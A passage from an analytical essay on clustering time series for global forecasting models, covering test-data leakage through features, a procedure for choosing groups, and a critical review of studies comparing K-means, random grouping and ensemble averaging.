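Ghannami (2025), in *Global Forecasting Model for LED Lumen Degradation*, proposes a way to avoid this search. The data are brightness measurements from 4,831 LED samples, each tested for 10,000 hours but with only 11 values recorded. Ghannami's clustering algorithm, GDMC, estimates which group of series will give the most accurate model, without repeated rounds of training and regrouping. Its aim is therefore closer to that of error-based grouping than to finding compact clusters of features. Features computed from only 11 values would also be very noisy. For example, a first autocorrelation near zero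 would have a standard error of about 0.30.

Ghannami reports that GDMC is much faster than an earlier iterative algorithm and gives better results. Even without clusters, a single LightGBM model cut the sMAPE by 44.5% and the MASE by 36.9% compared with the industry's standard extrapolation method, and clustering then improved the accuracy further. For very short series, pooling at all is likely to matter more than the number of groups.

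### Products near a boundary and products that change

If the analyst splits the earlier products, whose multipliers range from 0.1 to 0.9, into two groups at 0.5, a product with a true multiplier of 0.45 belongs in the lower group. But with 36 months of data, its estimated autocorrelation has a standard error of about 0.15, so the product has a 37% chance of ending up in the upper group. For a product with a true multiplier of 0.1, the chance is below 1%.

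Such mistakes do little harm to average accuracy, because a product near the boundary fits both models about equally badly. The two models' multipliers would be about 0.3 and 0.7, neither of which is close to 0.45. But the forecasts can become unstable if the analyst regroups the products every month. After a month 100 units above normal, the lower group's model forecasts 30 units above normal and the upper group's forecasts 70, so switching groups could move this product's forecast by 40 units although its sales pattern hasn't changed. She can reduce the jumps by using the single pool for products near a boundary or averaging forecasts over several groupings.

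To see how common the problem is, she can recompute the features without the last six months of data, group the products again, and compare the two groupings with the adjusted Rand index. A low value means that many products have no stable group.

Other products really do change. If a product's sales grew for two years and have been flat for one, features computed on all three years will still show a strong trend. Computing them on only recent months solves this but makes them noisier. *MARACATU* (Alves de Outeiro, 2026) tested this trade-off on smart meters in London. The meters train their models locally and send a server the parameters, along with a few features of their latest 6, 16 or 24 hours. The server uses these features to regroup the meters in every round of training. Overall, this did no better than grouping the meters by their model parameters, but with one of three clustering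 algorithms and 16-hour windows, it gave significantly better forecasts for all four kinds of model tested. The right window probably depends on the data, so it is another setting to choose on a validation period.

A retailer can also require more evidence before moving a product to a new group, for example by waiting until two reviews in a row place it there.

New products have no features to group them by. For a series with a short history, Ma and colleagues suggest forecasting its first observations with every group's model and with the single pool's model, then using whichever has the lowest error, which requires no retraining. This works for traffic, where a few hours give dozens of readings, but a new garden chair has only one reading a month, so the lowest error would mostly reflect chance. The retailer would do better to start with the single pool or a model for the product's category,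 and compute features once there are more than two years of sales.

### How test data leaks in through the features

Computing features on complete series lets the test months influence the groups, and the effect can be large. Suppose every product's sales follow a random walk with independent monthly steps of variance 1, so no model can beat the naive forecast. There are 36 training months and 12 test months. The analyst splits the products into those that rose and those that fell over all 48 months, then forecasts a constant monthly change for each group, estimated from the training months alone.

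If she measures the rise over all 48 months, including the test months, products in the rising group gain an average of 0.115 units a month in both the training and the test months. The model learns this figure, and its squared error 12 months ahead is 16% lower than the naive forecast's, but none of that improvement is real.

If she measures the rise over the 36 training months, the rising group's model learns a gain of 0.133 units a month. That gain is due to chance, and the average gain in the test months is zero. The squared error is now 21% higher than the naive forecast's, which correctly shows that the grouping is harmful.

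The same rule applies to every step that uses the data, including rescaling the features and filling in missing values. Ma and colleagues do all of this using the training period only. An analyst who uses a validation period to choose the number of groups must also calculate the features only from data before that period. Otherwise she will tend to choose too many groups.

### A procedure for choosing groups

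An analyst could put all this together as follows:

1. Reserve the latest months for a final test and the months before them for validation. Compute features, scaling and clusters on the earlier months only.
2. Train one model on everything, and a second one with the features as inputs. Choose the number of lags on the validation months.
3. Set a minimum group size, such as 50 training examples per parameter, and rule out any number of groups that breaks it.
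4. Cluster the series into two, three, five and eight groups, or as many as the minimum size allows, with several random starts. Train the models and record their validation errors, using more than one cut-off date if the series are long enough.
5. Pick the smallest number of groups whose error is close to the lowest. If one pool is about as good, keep one pool.
6. Compare each group's model with the single pool on that group's own series, and use the pool wherever it does better.
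7. Recompute the groups without the last few months. Use the pool for series that switch.
8. Fix these choices, refit the models on the training and validation months together, and run the final test once.
9. In use, give new products the pooled or category model, and review the groups a few times a year.

With 36 months of data, the retailer might use months 1 to 28 for training, 29 to 32 for validation and 33 to 36 for the test. The 28 training months are just enough to estimate a seasonal pattern. But if the data start in January, the validation months run from May to August, so the retailer can't use them to find out which grouping works best at Christmas.

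## Does the gain come from similarity or from having more models?

Comparing each group's model with the single pooled model, as in step 6 above, is enough to decide which model to use, but it doesn't show why the group models are more accurate. They may be more accurate only because they have more parameters in total, and if the analyst also averages forecasts from several groupings, some of the errors cancel out.

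Researchers use two controls to separate these effects from that of similarity. In random grouping, they randomly assign the series to the same number of groups and train the same models. If feature-based groups forecast better than random ones, the gain probably comes from which series were grouped together. In seed averaging, they train a network on the full pool several times from different random initial weights and average the forecasts. This shows how much averaging helps without any grouping.

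Ideally, the random groups also match the feature-based groups in size. K-means might split the retailer's 1,000 products into groups of 900, 90 and 10. The smallest group would then have only 240 training examples for a network with 449 parameters. Three random groups of about 333 products each would not have this problem.

### What random groups can and cannot do

Suppose the multipliers of different products have variance $V$, and each group's model uses the average multiplier of its $m$ products. If the groups are random, the expected squared gap between a product's own multiplier and the one its model uses is

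$$V\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right).$$

The gap is slightly smaller than $V$ because each product is part of its own group's average. The gap is zero when each product is its own group, as in the local model. It is 0.999$V$ in a single pool of 1,000 products and 0.99$V$ in ten random groups of 100.

In the earlier example, where multipliers ranged evenly from 0.1 to 0.9, this mismatch raised the single pool's squared error by 7.7% of the noise variance. Ten random groups would cut that by about 0.07 percentage points, but their extra parameters would add about 0.5 points, so the linear model's forecasts would get slightly worse. Ten perfectly sorted groups would cut the mismatch error by about 7.6 points.

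Montero-Manso and Hyndman found that random groups can improve a linear model. They split M4's 48,000 monthly series at random into ten equal groups and fitted a separate linear model to each. The ten models had a lower MASE than a single linear model fitted to all the series, and they also beat the local methods. Random groups helped to varying degrees in most of the other collections where a single model was too simple. Montero-Manso and Hyndman take these results as strong evidence for the benefit of "raw complexity", and as proof that global models don't owe their success to similar series. They do not recommend random grouping as a method.

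This result is surprising because, according to the formula, a random split into groups of 4,800 series should remove only about 1/4,800 of the mismatch. One possible explanation is that the formula wrongly assumes every series influences the model equally. Least squares gives the most weight to series with extreme values. If a few of these distort the pooled model, a random split confines each one to a tenth of the collection, and the groups without it get better models. In that case, the analyst could get the same benefit by limiting the influence of extreme series in a single pool.

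The experiment had no feature-based groups, so it can't show whether similarity adds anything to the effect of having more models.

### Eight datasets and three kinds of model

Godahewa and colleagues tested feature-based groups against both controls on eight datasets: CIF2016, the monthly series from M3, the monthly series from M4, daily visits to 997 Wikipedia pages, half-hourly electricity use in 300 Australian households, 1,405 monthly electricity series, 427 quarterly tourism series, and 767 monthly series of hospital patient counts. On each dataset they used three kinds of global model: an LSTM recurrent network, a small feed-forward network, and pooled linear regression.

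The first experiments used one grouping at a time. K-means and K-means++ used the number of clusters suggested by the elbow rule, X-means chose its own number, and a random split served as the control. Later experiments used clustered ensembles, which average forecasts from several different groupings of the same series. One version clusters the series into two groups, then three, and so on up to seven, and averages the six forecasts for each series. This requires 27 models, one for each group. Another version keeps the number of groups fixed and changes the random start of the clustering.

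The two networks also had a control that averaged five copies trained on the full pool from different seeds. Pooled regression doesn't need this control, because least squares gives the same answer every time.

### Results with a single grouping

The table shows a selection of the results.

| Mean sMAPE (%) | Model | One pool | K-means groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4 | Recurrent | 14.21 | 13.90 | 14.79 |
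| M4 | Feed-forward | 15.75 | 14.96 | 14.95 |
| M4 | Pooled regression | 13.77 | 13.30 | 13.77 |
| CIF2016 | Recurrent | 11.47 | 11.14 | 10.91 |
| Half-hourly electricity | Feed-forward | 38.72 | 45.04 | 38.51 |
| Web traffic | Recurrent | 46.52 | 47.49 | 46.91 |
| Web traffic | Pooled regression | 131.90 | 90.00 | 131.38 |

The M4 results show why K-means groups need to be compared with random ones. K-means cut the feed-forward network's error by 5%, but random groups did the same, so similarity does not seem to explain that gain. With pooled regression, K-means cut the error by 3.4% and random groups had no effect, so similarity does seem to explain the gain there. The recurrent network improved by 2% with K-means and got 4% worse with random groups.

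On CIF2016, where Bandara and colleagues had found a small gain from clustering, grouping the series with K-means again beat using a single recurrent network, but grouping them at random beat it by more.

K-means groups had a lower error than the single pool in 13 of the 24 combinations of dataset and model, and a lower error than random groups in 13, which is hardly better than chance. X-means groups beat random groups in 18 of the 24, but X-means may have used a different number of groups, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of similarity.

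In one of the larger failures, K-means raised the feed-forward network's error on half-hourly electricity by 16%. With K-means++ the error was 41.80, more than three points lower than with K-means. Such a wide gap between two similar methods suggests that the result depended heavily on the particular clusters or training runs. Pooled regression with K-means++ had an error of 23.12 on M4, but averaging over several K-means++ starts gave 13.30, so the higher figure is probably a misprint or one failed run.

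On the web traffic data, the effect of k-means depended on the base model. It made the recurrent network worse but cut the error of pooled regression by almost a third. Pooled regression was still much less accurate than exponential smoothing, which scored 52.54. Godahewa and colleagues took logarithms of the data for the networks but not for the regression, so pages with huge spikes in traffic may have dominated the pooled fit. K-means can put such pages in their own group, which a random split can't do. Taking logarithms might have fixed the problem without any grouping.

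The linear model's results are close to what the formula predicts. Random groups changed its error by no more than 0.4% on any of the eight datasets. K-means groups reduced its error by more than 3% on four datasets and raised it by at most 1.5% on the other four.

### Why averaging over groupings helps

Godahewa and colleagues explain the benefit of averaging with a result that Krogh and Vedelsby published in 1995. If $k$ models give forecasts $F_1,\dots,F_k$ with average $\bar F$, and the actual value is $Y$, then

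$$(\bar F-Y)^2=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(F_i-Y)^2-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(F_i-\bar F)^2.$$

Suppose a product sells 100 units and three models forecast 90, 105 and 114. Their squared errors are 100, 25 and 196, which average 107. The average forecast is 103, with a squared error of 9. The difference, 98, equals the average squared distance of the three forecasts from 103.

The last term can't be negative, so the squared error of the average forecast is never higher than the average squared error of the individual forecasts, though it can be higher than the squared error of the best individual forecast. The gain is larger when the forecasts differ more, so averaging five networks that learn nearly the same thing from the same pool helps little. Changing the groups gives each network different training data, which should make the forecasts differ more.

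Averaging also softens the boundaries between groups. Suppose the analyst can sort products perfectly into equal groups by multiplier. With two groups, the model for the product with a true multiplier of 0.45 uses 0.30, which is much too low. With three to seven groups, the models use 0.50, 0.40, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.50. The average of all six is 0.44, so averaging in effect gives the product a model centred close to its own multiplier, although none of the groupings had a group centred there.

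In the experiments, averaging over two to seven K-means groupings gave a lower error than a single K-means grouping in 20 of 24 combinations. On the half-hourly electricity data, the feed-forward network's error, which had risen to 45.04, fell to 37.91, slightly below the single pool's 38.72. The extra computing time was moderate. On the web traffic data, one recurrent network took 68 minutes including tuning, and the clustered ensemble took 109.

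### Feature-based and random groups after averaging

The next table gives the recurrent network's results. The three columns on the right average over two to seven groups.

| Mean sMAPE (%) | One pool | Five seeds | Random groupings | K-means groupings | Time-warping groupings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3 | 14.82 | 14.74 | 14.64 | 14.33 | 14.14 |
| M4 | 14.21 | 14.39 | 14.04 | 13.65 | 13.48 |
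| CIF2016 | 11.47 | 10.98 | 10.81 | 10.77 | 11.10 |
| Half-hourly electricity | 34.96 | 34.94 | 35.28 | 34.83 | 34.79 |
| Monthly electricity | 26.76 | 26.72 | 25.69 | 25.23 | 25.64 |
| Web traffic | 46.52 | 46.42 | 47.03 | 46.88 | 46.99 |
| Tourism | 15.99 | 16.21 | 16.49 | 16.39 | 16.46 |
| Hospital patients | 19.80 | 19.76 | 19.41 | 19.30 | 19.40 |

K-means groupings beat random groupings on all eight datasets. They also did so on all eight with pooled regression and on six with the feed-forward network, for a total of 22 out of 24 comparisons. This is the study's best evidence that grouping series with similar features helps, because both ensembles have the same number of models and average the same number of forecasts. The advantage is usually small, with a median error reduction of 1.7%.

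The 24 comparisons are not independent, because the three models were tested on the same eight datasets. But on every dataset, K-means beat random grouping with at least two of the three models. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of this would be 1 in 256 for eight independent datasets. The true chance is somewhat higher, because M3 and M4 are similar collections and both electricity datasets come from the same Australian company.

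The share of the gain that comes from similarity varies a lot between datasets. On M4, the clustered ensemble lowered the recurrent network's error by 0.56 points. Random groupings lowered it by 0.17, so about 70% of the gain depended on the features. On CIF2016, the clustered ensemble lowered the error by 0.70 points, but random groupings lowered it by 0.66 and averaging five seeds by 0.49, so the features added almost nothing. Comparing the clustered ensemble only with the single pool would show a larger gain on CIF2016 without revealing how little of it came from the features.

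For the networks, random groupings were not clearly better than seed averaging, with lower error in 7 of 16 cases. Training more networks on random parts of the data therefore seems to add little beyond seed averaging.

Averaging five seeds made the M4 forecasts worse than those of the single network, at 14.39 against 14.21. An average should do at least about as well as its typical member, so the single network was probably a lucky run. The difference of 0.18 points is more than half of the 0.31 points that a single K-means grouping gained on the same data. Small differences between single runs are therefore weak evidence about grouping. Luck may also partly explain why seed averaging did worse than the single network on the tourism data.

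Germain and Vrins (2026), in *Clagging*, made a similar comparison outside forecasting, on ten ordinary regression datasets. They clustered each dataset's training examples into one group, then two, and so on up to 14, and trained a model on each of the 105 groups. To predict a new example, they gave more weight to models whose cluster centres were close to it. As a control, they used bagging, which trains models on random samples of the data and averages their predictions. With seven kinds of model on each dataset, clustering beat equally weighted bagging significantly in 51 of 70 cases and lost in four.

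Their results also show that the cluster models have to match the example. Giving all 105 models equal weight was worse than weighting them by distance in 65 of the 70 cases. The simpler rule, which averages only the models for the clusters that contain the example, was statistically tied with distance weighting in 37 cases and worse in 27. The clustered ensembles for time series use this simpler rule, so weighting by distance might improve them a little. However, the bagging control doesn't measure the effect of splitting the data at random, because bagging gives each model a sample as large and as varied as the full data.

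### Distance-based groups and specialists

Godahewa and colleagues also grouped the raw series by dynamic time warping, using K-medoids. The forecast error, averaged over two to seven groups, was lower than with K-means on features in 11 of 24 combinations of dataset and model. The feed-forward network did better with time warping on six of the eight datasets, while pooled regression did better with features on six.

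For the recurrent network, the study ranks time warping first among the clustered ensembles, but the published mean errors don't quite support this. Based on those errors, K-means has an average rank of 2.4 among the seven ensembles and time warping 3.3, although time warping was better on M3, M4 and half-hourly electricity. The retailer could reasonably use either. Features are easier to explain and quicker to compute than time warping, which takes about half a million distances to compare 1,000 products pair by pair.

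The ensemble of specialists, which groups series by forecast error, beat the random groupings in 19 of 24 combinations but beat the K-means groupings in only seven. This supports error-based grouping less strongly than the simulations by López-Oriona and colleagues did. The comparison is uneven, though, because the ensemble of specialists averages two forecasts for each series and the clustered ensemble averages six. Godahewa and colleagues also note that they used a generic version of the specialist method, with different base models from those in Smyl's winning M4 entry and without expert tuning for each dataset.

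### How the design affects the comparison

For M3 and M4, Godahewa and colleagues split the "one pool" into six subject categories, such as finance and industry, trained a separate model on each, and formed clusters within them. The gains on these datasets were therefore measured against grouping by label, which makes them stronger evidence for grouping by features. But the study doesn't show how the clusters would compare with a single model trained on all 48,000 M4 series.

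The way the study tuned its models probably hurt the single pool. It chose settings such as the size of each network on a random subset of the series, about as large as one group in the biggest split. The instructions for the study's code (rakshitha123, *Localised_Ensembles*) give the usual share as one seventh, which is about ten series for CIF2016. The study used the same settings for every version, including the single network trained on all the series.

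Settings that suit a seventh of the data are probably too restrictive for a model trained on all of it. The feed-forward network could have at most 12 hidden units, even on M4, whereas Montero-Manso and Hyndman's pooled network had five layers of 32 units. The study did not test a larger single network, so part of the gain over one pool may come from the pooled network being too small. This doesn't affect the comparison between K-means and random groups, because both used the same settings.

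Leaked test data would affect that comparison, because only the feature-based groups could benefit from it. The published pseudocode leaves it unclear whether there was a leak. Under rakshitha123's instructions, users supply the datasets and "the corresponding results files" separately. If the results files contain the actual test values, the clustering step may never have used them, but the instructions don't make this clear. Someone rerunning the study could settle the question by computing the features on the training months alone and checking whether K-means still beats random grouping.

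The significance test is another weak point. Godahewa and colleagues report that twelve of the global models beat the local methods significantly. The test they describe compares 47 models using one mean error for each of seven datasets, with M4 left out. With only seven values per model, a two-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test can't give a p-value below 0.016. The correction they name, applied to all 1,081 pairs of models, would require at least one p-value below 0.00005 for any difference to be significant. It is therefore unclear how they reached this result, and the consistency of the mean errors across datasets is better evidence than the test.

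### Do homogeneous series gain nothing from grouping?

Godahewa and colleagues say the recurrent network failed on web traffic because that dataset is homogeneous. If most pages behave alike, one set of parameters suits them all, and splitting them only leaves each model with less data. They conclude that clustered ensembles help when the series are diverse.

Labels from other researchers give this idea some support. Montero-Manso and Hyndman call M3, M4 and CIF2016 heterogeneous and the tourism data homogeneous, though they describe these labels as loose and subjective. K-means ensembles improved both kinds of network by 3% to 14% on the three heterogeneous datasets, but made them worse by 2.5% and 5% on the tourism data.

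The web traffic data fit the explanation less well. Montero-Manso and Hyndman describe the full Wikipedia collection of 115,084 pages as homogeneous in the type of data but heterogeneous in its patterns. The results suggest that the 997 pages in this study vary too. With pooled regression, K-means groups cut the error by almost a third, while random groups barely changed it. If the pages were interchangeable, both kinds of groups would contain the same mix and have about the same error. The pages must therefore differ in some way that affects a linear model fitted without taking logarithms of the data.

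The recurrent network received the same pages with logarithms taken and the seasonal pattern removed, and it can adapt its forecasts to each page's recent traffic. This may have left few differences between pages for the groups to capture. Pooled regression also gained 4% from K-means on the tourism data, where both networks lost accuracy. Grouping therefore seems to help when the series differ in ways that the chosen model can't handle by itself. If so, whether a dataset is homogeneous depends on the model and how the data were prepared, and an analyst can't judge it from the source of the series.

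### Averaging a global model with local ones

If much of the gain comes from averaging forecasts that differ, the retailer could also average a global model with local ones. Godahewa and colleagues combined the recurrent network with exponential smoothing and ARIMA. For the half-hourly data, they used two related local methods instead. They did this with the single network and with each clustered ensemble.

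| Mean sMAPE (%) | One network plus two local methods | K-means ensemble plus two local methods | Best clustered ensemble alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3 | 13.54 | 13.46 | 13.91 |
| M4 | 12.73 | 12.67 | 12.87 |
| CIF2016 | 11.25 | 11.10 | 10.77 |
| Half-hourly electricity | 34.75 | 34.70 | 34.79 |
| Monthly electricity | 23.75 | 23.69 | 24.06 |
| Web traffic | 48.07 | 48.49 | 46.88 |
| Tourism | 14.26 | 14.40 | 15.16 |
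| Hospital patients | 17.36 | 17.30 | 17.43 |

The last column gives the lowest error of any feature-based or distance-based clustered ensemble, using whichever of the three base models did best on the test data. This choice favors the clustered ensembles, but one ungrouped network averaged with two local methods still had a lower error on six of the eight datasets. The exceptions were CIF2016 and web traffic, where exponential smoothing was clearly worse than the network.

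Grouping made little difference once the local methods were part of the average. On M4, K-means groupings lowered the recurrent network's error by 0.56 points but the combined forecast's error by only 0.06. The local methods already fit each series separately, so they may provide much of the same benefit as grouping. For a retailer that already runs exponential smoothing on every product, averaging those forecasts with one pooled model is simpler than maintaining 27 group models, and it was also more accurate on most of these datasets.
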